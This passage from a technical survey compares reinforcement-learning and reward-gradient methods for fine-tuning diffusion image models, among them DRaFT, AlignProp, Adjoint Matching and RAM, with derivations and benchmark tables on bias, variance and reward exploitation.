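The exact value gradient is unknown, so Xu and colleagues approximated it from the 128 trajectories generated for each prompt. They also used 40 denoising steps for the measurement, whereas training used 10. Fewer, longer steps lower the noise-based variance, so based on the formula for $\kappa$, the first gap would probably be nearer 4 than 14 in training.

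### Lower variance was not enough

The same experiments are equally strong evidence that variance is only part of the problem. Training on the lower-variance estimate failed with the time weights from the derivation and was fast only after Xu and colleagues replaced them with AWM's.

At $\eta_t = 1$, the objective that failed is AWM's reward-weighted loss with the likelihood bound's weight, $(1-t)/t$. This is the version closest to the theory, but its weight is 81 times larger at $t = 0.1$ than at $t = 0.9$ and grows without limit near the finished image.

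Xu and colleagues propose choosing weights that keep the size of each step's update bounded. Flow-GRPO's updates contain a factor of $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, which is unbounded as $t$ approaches zero. AWM, DiffusionNFT and GRPO-Guard all avoid this. The rule excludes some bad choices but does not determine the best one, so they tested weights of the form $t^\alpha$ on the value-gradient term:

- The noise-based estimate was not very sensitive to the choice.
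- The deterministic estimate was more stable with a larger $\alpha$, which emphasises the noisy steps, but it still needed a decaying learning rate.
- The kernel estimate was stable with a larger $\alpha$ and needed no further changes.

The loss also has a quadratic term, which penalises moving away from the model that generated the samples. For the deterministic and kernel estimates, a weight of $(1-t)^\alpha$ worked best, so the penalty is strongest near the finished image. Multiplying the penalty by the advantage made training unstable with all three estimates. (In describing the final recipe, the paper swaps the two weights, which looks like a slip.)

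An ablation separates the effect of the kernel estimate from that of the weights. It starts from DiffusionNFT without its EMA-KL term, which normally stabilises training by keeping the model close to a running average of itself.

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT without EMA-KL | Unstable, failed after 60 GPU hours |
| Kernel estimate added | More stable, but worse performance |
| New weight on the value gradient also added | More stable and better performance |
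| New weight on the quadratic term also added | 23.52 after 60 GPU hours |
| Original DiffusionNFT, with EMA-KL | 23.38 after 160 GPU hours |

The kernel estimate alone hurt performance, possibly because of its bandwidth. At $h = 1$, the kernel can switch abruptly from one image to another between neighbouring steps, so Xu and colleagues trained with a larger $h$, which smooths the estimate but adds bias and variance. The 67.5% reduction therefore does not describe the estimator they trained with.

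The complete recipe learned text rendering twice as fast as AWM and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT. On PickScore and GenEval it performed about as well as both, without some of their extra techniques. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between Flow-GRPO and the newer methods to variance reduction, but their results suggest that time weighting also contributes.

### When subtracting a baseline biases the loss

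Subtracting a baseline leaves the score-function gradient unchanged because the gradient of an exact log-density averages to zero. AWM's loss does not use an exact log-density, and *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) shows that the guarantee then fails whenever the trained velocity differs from $v_q$, the average velocity for the images that the sampler produced.

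Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the velocity with respect to the weights. For one noised image, the gradient of the reward-weighted loss is

$$2A\,J^\top(v_\theta - v) = 2A\,J^\top(v_q - v) + 2A\,J^\top(v_\theta - v_q).$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward doesn't change the expected value of the term with $v_q - v$, because $v$ averages to $v_q$ at each noisy image. But it adds $-2b\,\mathbb E[J^\top(v_\theta - v_q)]$ to the term with $v_\theta - v_q$, which is generally not zero. For example, if $J = 1$, $b = 10$ and $v_\theta$ is 0.2 above $v_q$, this adds $-4$ to the gradient, and gradient descent then pushes $v_\theta$ further above $v_q$.

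The effect is smaller than this example suggests. Without a baseline, an average reward of 10 would add about $+4$ to the gradient and pull $v_\theta$ back towards $v_q$. If the baseline is the group's mean reward, the two largely cancel, leaving

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(m_t - b)\,J^\top(v_\theta - v_q)\big],$$

where $m_t$ is the expected reward given the noisy image. When $m_t$ is below average, this term pushes $v_\theta$ away from $v_q$. The practical danger is therefore probably instability caused by low-reward images more than a steady drift in one direction. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a quadratic penalty multiplied by the advantage destabilises training.

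The network's velocity can differ from the average velocity for the sampled images. Classifier-free guidance changes which images the sampler makes, and stored images may come from an older model. Even with fresh, unguided samples, the two do not match exactly if the network is imperfect.

Luo's remedy, iTDM, keeps only the term with $v_q - v$, so a baseline leaves its expected gradient unchanged. To estimate $v_q$, iTDM trains a second set of LoRA weights on the generated images with the ordinary denoising loss. A separate penalty keeps the main model close to the pretrained one. The baseline leaves the expected gradient exactly unchanged only if the second set of weights has learned $v_q$ perfectly, but iTDM at least estimates $v_q$, whereas AWM assumes that it equals $v_\theta$.

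The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the "stored" rows, every image came from the pretrained model, which scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on OCR with guidance.

| Training images | Reward | AWM | DiffusionNFT | iTDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, unguided | GenEval | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| New, unguided | OCR | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New, guided | GenEval | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
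| New, guided | OCR | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Stored, guided | GenEval | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Stored, guided | OCR | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

DiffusionNFT nearly matches iTDM on new, unguided images but falls far behind when guidance or stored images create a mismatch. AWM's results fit this explanation less well, because its OCR score is as high with stored images as with new, unguided ones. Luo gave every method the same penalty for deviating from the pretrained model, which may have suited some methods better than others.

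Unguided training on text rendering lowered scores on the preference predictor HPSv2.1 from 20.40 to 14.86 for DiffusionNFT and to 18.25 for iTDM. With guidance, iTDM scored 27.98, almost the same as the base model's 27.90.

### How much do the losses differ?

Three of these methods turn out to be nearly the same regression. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, write the loss for one noised image as

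$$a\,\|v_\theta - (\epsilon - x_0)\|^2 + b(a)\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{anc}}\|^2,$$

where $a$ is a weight based on the reward and $v_{\text{anc}}$ is an anchor, a velocity that the model should stay close to. They call this velocity matching, and it needs no likelihoods or importance ratios. On fresh samples, AWM has the same gradient as one version of it, and so does RAM, a method that Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, derived from control theory. DiffusionNFT is another special case.

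| Method | Weight $a$ | Anchor | Anchor strength $b(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Advantage | Pretrained model | Constant |
| RAM | Reward weight | Pretrained model | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | $2r-1$ | Running average of the model | $\beta - a$ |

RAM reached Flow-GRPO's highest reward in up to 50 times fewer training steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with slightly less computation per step. RAM's gradient has the same form as AWM's, so the different theory behind RAM is unlikely to explain its speed.

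*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this by comparing two losses, both used with the likelihood bound and a deterministic sampler. Over three runs of each, the confidence intervals overlapped completely. The versions based on the bound also needed substantially fewer GPU hours than one based on trajectory likelihoods. The paper concludes that how a method estimates the likelihood matters more than the exact loss.

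Tuning can still matter a lot. Choi and colleagues compare methods trained jointly on OCR accuracy and several measures of image quality, taking the scores for the older methods from an earlier paper. AWM reached an OCR accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO, 0.93 for DiffusionNFT and 0.95 for velocity matching. The advantage over Flow-GRPO reported in the AWM paper therefore does not hold in every setting.

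Their compute measurements help to separate the effect of lower variance from other savings. For a batch of 256 videos on the 1.3-billion-parameter model Wan2.1, one training iteration took 5.8 GPU hours with velocity matching, 13.5 with Flow-GRPO and 14.5 with DanceGRPO. Velocity matching used less compute because it sampled without guidance and trained at fewer noise levels. A method could therefore be more than twice as fast per iteration even if its gradient had the same variance.

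A better training target does not correct flaws in the reward. When Choi and colleagues trained on a set of video rewards that included motion quality, the videos became almost static, and a benchmark measure of movement fell from 54.17 to 2.78. Adding a reward for visible motion raised the score to 75.00.

### Choosing between bias and variance on a fixed budget

A biased estimate is sometimes a better use of limited computation than an unbiased one. Lee and colleagues examine this by writing many fine-tuning methods as regression onto the sum of the pretrained data score and an estimate of the value gradient, which they call reward score matching. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not fit the formula exactly.

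For methods that multiply the reward by a step's noise, they find that the variance of the value-gradient estimate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac1K\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\Omega_t}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of branches at that step, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of its noise and $\Omega_t$ is the effect of the data score on the step's mean. Using the same number of branches everywhere therefore leaves some steps with much noisier estimates than others.

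On a two-dimensional problem with a known value gradient, completing every trajectory and scoring the result was unbiased but required many samples. When the number of samples was limited, it was often more accurate to stop early, predict the finished sample and score the prediction. The prediction introduces bias, but it averages over the remaining randomness, which reduces the variance. Subtracting the mean reward also reduced the error without requiring more samples.

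In image models, the best allocation of branches depended on the reward. For an aesthetic reward, Lee and colleagues improved on TempFlow-GRPO by moving branches to the later steps, where the variance was highest. They stopped training on one late step because it remained too noisy to be worth the computation. For GenEval, which depends mostly on the layout set by the early steps, they concentrated the branches on those steps. This reached a score of 0.97 five times faster than TempFlow-GRPO, although they took TempFlow-GRPO's curve from its published figure instead of rerunning it.

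## When is it better to differentiate through the reward?

ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects their scores. The score-function estimator doesn't use this information, but pathwise methods do. In 2023, two groups reported that pathwise methods trained Stable Diffusion faster than DDPO, one by a factor of about 25 and the other by a factor of more than 200. However, these methods need a reward with a useful gradient, and some researchers suspect that following this gradient makes a flawed reward easier to exploit.

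### The chain rule through the denoising steps

Write each step as its mean plus noise, $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) + \sigma_t\epsilon_t$, and hold the noise draws fixed. The finished image is then an ordinary function of the weights. Changing the weights alters $x_{t-1}$ directly and also through $x_t$:

$$\frac{dx_{t-1}}{d\theta} = J_t + M_t\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta}, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}, \quad M_t = \frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial x_t}.$$

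Backpropagation starts with the reward's gradient at the finished image, $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$, and carries it back one step at a time:

$$g_t = M_t^\top g_{t-1}, \qquad \nabla_\theta\, r(x_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t^\top g_{t-1}.$$

The score-function estimator has the same form, with $r(x_0)\,\epsilon_t/\sigma_t$ in place of $g_{t-1}$. For a smooth reward, the two estimators have the same average. The pathwise estimator also works when $\sigma_t = 0$, so it can train a deterministic sampler.

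In the two-step chain with reward $x_0^2$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the pathwise estimate is $2x_0(x_1 + \theta x_2)$. It averages 0.75, the true gradient, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, compared with 3.9 for the score-function estimate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient therefore takes about 430 trajectories instead of 2,750.

Differentiating through the reward takes a lot of memory with a real model. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that storing the network's intermediate values for all 50 steps would take about a terabyte for one image. Training only LoRA weights halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores little more than the noisy images and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, brings it down to 15 gigabytes. The recomputation roughly doubles the processing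 time per update.

Checkpointing doesn't stop the product of the matrices $M_t$ from making the gradient very large or very small. Fifty matrices that each stretch the gradient by 10% multiply its length by about 117, while fifty that each shrink it by 10% leave about 0.5% of its length.

### DRaFT and AlignProp

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which backpropagates through the whole sampling chain, and DRaFT-K, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps. They found that gradients exploded as $K$ grew, and that limiting the gradient's size only partly fixed this. Backpropagating through just the last step ($K = 1$) gave the best reward for a given amount of computation.

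DRaFT-LV, a lower-variance version of DRaFT-1, also differentiates through one denoising step, but it computes more than one gradient from each image. It adds a little noise to the finished image, denoises it once, and differentiates the reward of the result. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 and added only about 10% to the computation, because it didn't require generating new images.

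When Prabhudesai and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model with full backpropagation, it collapsed within two epochs and generated the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, therefore backpropagates through only the last $K$ denoising steps, with a new $K$ drawn at random between 0 and 50 for each update.

Both methods beat DDPO by a wide margin. Clark and colleagues report a speedup of more than 200 times on the aesthetic reward, using corrected results from DDPO's authors. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on one set of animals and tested on another, the aesthetic score was 5.64 for the original model, 6.82 for DDPO and 8.71 for AlignProp. In a separate test with HPSv2 as the reward, human raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons.

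AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. But the original model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so both times are for a very small improvement.

In later work with learned rewards, Ren and colleagues also found that AlignProp reached higher rewards than DDPO, although AlignProp collapsed as training continued. But DDPO is no longer the right baseline, because gradient-free methods have since become much faster. We can't use the 2023 speedups to judge how reward gradients compare with these newer methods.

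### What does truncation leave out?

Truncation drops the earlier steps' terms from the gradient. In the two-step chain, if only the last step is kept, the estimate averages 0.5 instead of 0.75, but its variance falls from 2.4 to 1.0. With fewer than 23 trajectories, the truncated estimate has the smaller mean squared error. With more, the full gradient is better, because extra trajectories reduce the variance but not the bias from truncation.

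AlignProp's random truncation reduces this bias but does not remove it. The last steps appear in almost every update and the earliest ones in very few, and the formula does not reweight them to correct for this. If the truncation kept one or two steps with equal probability, the toy estimate would average 0.625.

Training on the last step can improve more than texture, because the earlier steps, which determine the layout, share the same weights. After training with DRaFT-LV on a mixture of rewards, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. Clark and colleagues also switched the LoRA weights on and off during sampling and found that the early steps needed them too.

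Results differ on the best $K$, even with the same reward. On HPSv2, Clark and colleagues found that smaller values worked better, while Prabhudesai and colleagues scored 2.91 with $K=1$, 3.14 with $K=10$ and 3.30 with a random $K$. Ren and colleagues saw worse collapse on the aesthetic reward with shorter truncation, although DRaFT-1 had worked well with the same reward and base model. The best $K$ probably depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so there is little reason to trust any one value.

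### Combining both kinds of gradient

Ren and colleagues propose the Recursive Likelihood Ratio (RLR) optimizer, which is meant to cover every step without backpropagating through the whole chain. Up to notation, its estimate is

$$J_1^\top\nabla r(x_0)\;+\;r(x_0)\,D_j^\top\frac{\epsilon_j}{\sigma_j}\;+\;\sum_{i\in C} r(x_0)\,\frac{\xi_i}{s}.$$

- The term with $\nabla r$ backpropagates through the reward and the last denoising step, as DRaFT-1 does.
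- The term with $D_j$ covers a short block of steps at a random position. $D_j$ is the derivative of the block's final mean with respect to the weights, and $\epsilon_j$ is the noise that the sampler adds there. For a block of one step, this is DDPO's term.
- The sum covers the remaining steps, $C$. At each of them, the program adds random noise $s\,\xi_i$ to the network's weights and multiplies that noise by the reward.

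Ren and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased, but this needs two qualifications. Adding noise to the weights gives the gradient for a model with noisy weights, though the difference should be small when $s$ is small. The formula also appears to count the last step twice, because $C$ excludes only the random block. In the two-step chain, this would give 1.25 instead of 0.75. Excluding the last step from the other terms would fix this.

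The claim of lower variance is less convincing. The paper's own comparison ranks weight noise as the estimator type with the highest variance, above reinforcement learning, yet RLR uses it for nearly all of the 50 steps. For images, the paper sets the noise scale $s$ to 0.001. With a constant reward of 1, each weight-noise term would then have a standard deviation of 1,000 for every weight. Subtracting a baseline would remove this variance, but the formula doesn't include one.

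The proof is also inconclusive. It assigns zero variance to the backpropagation term, although reward gradients differ between images, and it presents a lower bound on the variance as an upper bound. A separate proposition states that pathwise gradients never have more variance than weight-noise estimates, but the earlier example of the sharply peaked function $\exp(-kx^2)$ shows that this isn't true of every smooth reward.

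The experimental results are better than the theory would suggest. This table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on unseen prompts, with the total memory where Ren and colleagues report it. (Papers multiply HPSv2 by different constants.)

| Method | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.08 | 4.42 | 32.90 | – |
| DDPO | 22.79 | 5.52 | 52.06 | 12.4 GB |
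| AlignProp | 27.02 | 6.02 | 67.18 | 103.9 GB |
| RLR, last-step term only | 23.66 | 5.78 | 60.07 | – |
| RLR without weight noise | 26.70 | 5.92 | 63.85 | – |
| RLR without the random block | 27.07 | 6.23 | 68.35 | – |
| RLR, complete | 29.22 | 6.65 | 76.55 | 22.4 GB |

Each term helps, including the weight noise. On a video benchmark, RLR's weighted average was 84.6, compared with 83.5 for a backpropagation method and 80.8 for DDPO. But Ren and colleagues infer variance from how fast the reward rises instead of measuring it, so the reason for RLR's success remains unclear. AlignProp also uses much more memory in their experiments than in the AlignProp paper, partly because their version moves stored values to the computer's main memory instead of recomputing them.

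### Adjoint Matching turns the gradient into a target

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, use reward gradients to train the network by regression. They start from the usual objective with a KL penalty, whose solution is the pretrained distribution tilted towards high rewards. For a flow-matching model, the best velocity is

$$v^*(x_t) = v_{\text{pre}}(x_t) - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\nabla V^*(x_t),$$

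where $V^*$ is the expected final reward minus the remaining penalty under the optimal model. The unknown part is $\nabla V^*$, which the method estimates in three stages:

1. Generate a trajectory with the current model and a noisy sampler.
2. Start with $a_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$ and carry it backwards through the *pretrained* model's steps, $a_t = M_{t,\text{pre}}^\top a_{t-1}$.
3. Train the network to output $v_{\text{pre}}(x_t) - \tfrac12\sigma_t^2 a_t$ at each noisy image, treating this target as fixed data.

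The training stage can process one step at a time, so the program never has to hold the whole chain's intermediate values.

An exact pathwise calculation would use the fine-tuned model's Jacobians and include the gradient of the future penalty. These extra terms average to zero at the optimum, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop them and call the result the lean adjoint. This saves computation and can lower the variance. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the update is not the true gradient before training reaches the optimum. However, the optimum is still the only solution at which the expected loss is stationary. *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle* (2026) extends the theory to a wider class of control problems, under further assumptions.

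The sampler must also add enough noise during training for the finished image to be independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this a memoryless schedule, and for flow matching it is $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$. With less noise, a penalty on each step leads to the wrong distribution, because it can't change how often the sampler starts from noise that tends to produce high-reward images. After training, developers can sample without adding noise at each step.

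They tested the method on their own text-to-image model, using ImageReward as the reward and training each method for roughly the same amount of time. The scores below are for sampling without noise.

| Method | CLIP match to prompt | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
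| Backpropagation with the same KL objective | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, moderate reward weight | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, high reward weight | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At nearly the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching kept much more diversity than DRaFT-1. It also did better than ordinary backpropagation on the same objective in the available time, so the KL penalty alone doesn't explain its scores. The experiments included no score-function method.

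### Removing the reward gradient again

Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) keeps the regression but needs only the reward's value. Bergmeister and colleagues replace the reward gradient with the value-gradient estimate behind AWM and DiffusionNFT. As in those methods, the program trains on noised copies of finished images, here towards the target

$$v_{\text{pre}}(x_t) + r(x_0)\big[(\epsilon-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t)\big].$$

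In practice, RAM uses an advantage as $r$. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This requires only reward values, so RAM can train on GenEval and OCR accuracy, which give Adjoint Matching no useful gradient.

RAM's derivation leaves out the gradient of the future KL penalty. The omission causes no error at the start of training, or when the pretrained model is Gaussian and the reward is linear. In general, RAM agrees with the KL optimum only for small rewards. Suppose the KL weight is 1 and a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two pictures whose rewards differ by 2. The KL optimum gives the better picture a weight of 0.88, but solving RAM's condition at that noisy image gives 0.81, so in this case RAM moves too little towards the reward.

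Bergmeister and colleagues tried several ways to restore the missing term on a two-dimensional problem. All had higher variance than RAM, and the best one required a backward pass through a stored trajectory. RAM deliberately drops the term, accepting bias in exchange for lower variance and less computation.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RAM scored 0.97 on GenEval after 270 training steps. DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 after 900 and AWM 0.83 after 300, although AWM's own paper used larger batches. On PickScore, RAM reached 23.67, compared with 23.29 to 23.39 for the other three methods. Bergmeister and colleagues argue that RAM needs much less compute than Adjoint Matching, but they did not directly compare the two on images.

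### Do reward gradients make exploitation easier?

There is good reason to suspect that differentiating through a reward network makes its flaws easier to exploit. Neural networks have adversarial examples, images with small changes that greatly alter the network's output, and the gradient points towards such changes. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by rewarding a diffusion model for making animals that a classifier would mistake for cats. The model kept the animals' shapes and added cat-like textures.

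With the same sampler and a smooth reward, the score-function and pathwise gradients have the same expected value. Given enough samples, both would push the model towards the same flaws. Any difference in the final images must come from how fast each method reaches those flaws, from truncation, or from other parts of the training.

The best evidence for the suspicion comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on 1.5 million prompts. DRaFT scored almost as high on ImageReward as their score-function method, but people ranked its images lower. ReFL also ranked poorly, but its reward was much higher, so that comparison is less informative. However, the score-function method also trained on real images, which may explain why its images ranked higher than DRaFT's.

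Other results point the other way. People strongly preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's, and Adjoint Matching kept more diversity than DRaFT-1 while also using reward gradients. Gradient-free methods can damage images just as badly. After training on OCR accuracy, Bergmeister and colleagues measured ImageReward on unrelated prompts:

| Method | OCR accuracy | ImageReward on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
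| No fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| AWM | 0.97 | −0.85 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | −0.97 |

None of these methods differentiates the reward. We can conclude that reward gradients can speed up exploitation, but not that avoiding them prevents it. A fair test would give both kinds of method the same penalty and compare human ratings at the same reward, but none of these experiments does that.

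### Choosing a method

Reward gradients usually work best when the reward is smooth and agrees well with what people want, and each image takes a lot of compute to generate. DRaFT-LV is a sensible starting point for a short run, and Adjoint Matching is better if diversity matters.

A developer can sometimes replace a stepped reward, such as an object count or a spelling check, with a smooth approximation. Clark and colleagues replaced JPEG file size with the error after a differentiable version of JPEG compression, and used a detector's confidence to add or remove objects. The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* also describes training a differentiable substitute for the reward. But fine-tuning then optimises for the substitute, including its errors. When a reliable check is available only as a black box, using it directly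 with a gradient-free method is usually better.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Memory for backpropagation | Needs from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | None | High | One step | Value |
| Full DRaFT | None if the reward is smooth | Often low, but gradients can explode | All steps, or less with recomputation | Gradient |
| DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-LV | Omit earlier steps | Low, especially DRaFT-LV | One step | Gradient |
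| AlignProp | Underweights earlier steps | Often low | Up to all steps, or less with recomputation | Gradient |
| RLR | Small if it counts the last step once | Not established | A short block | Value and gradient |
| Adjoint Matching | Inexact gradient, correct optimum | Lower than the full adjoint near the optimum | One step | Gradient |
| RAM | Approximates the KL optimum | Lowest in its two-dimensional test | One step | Value |
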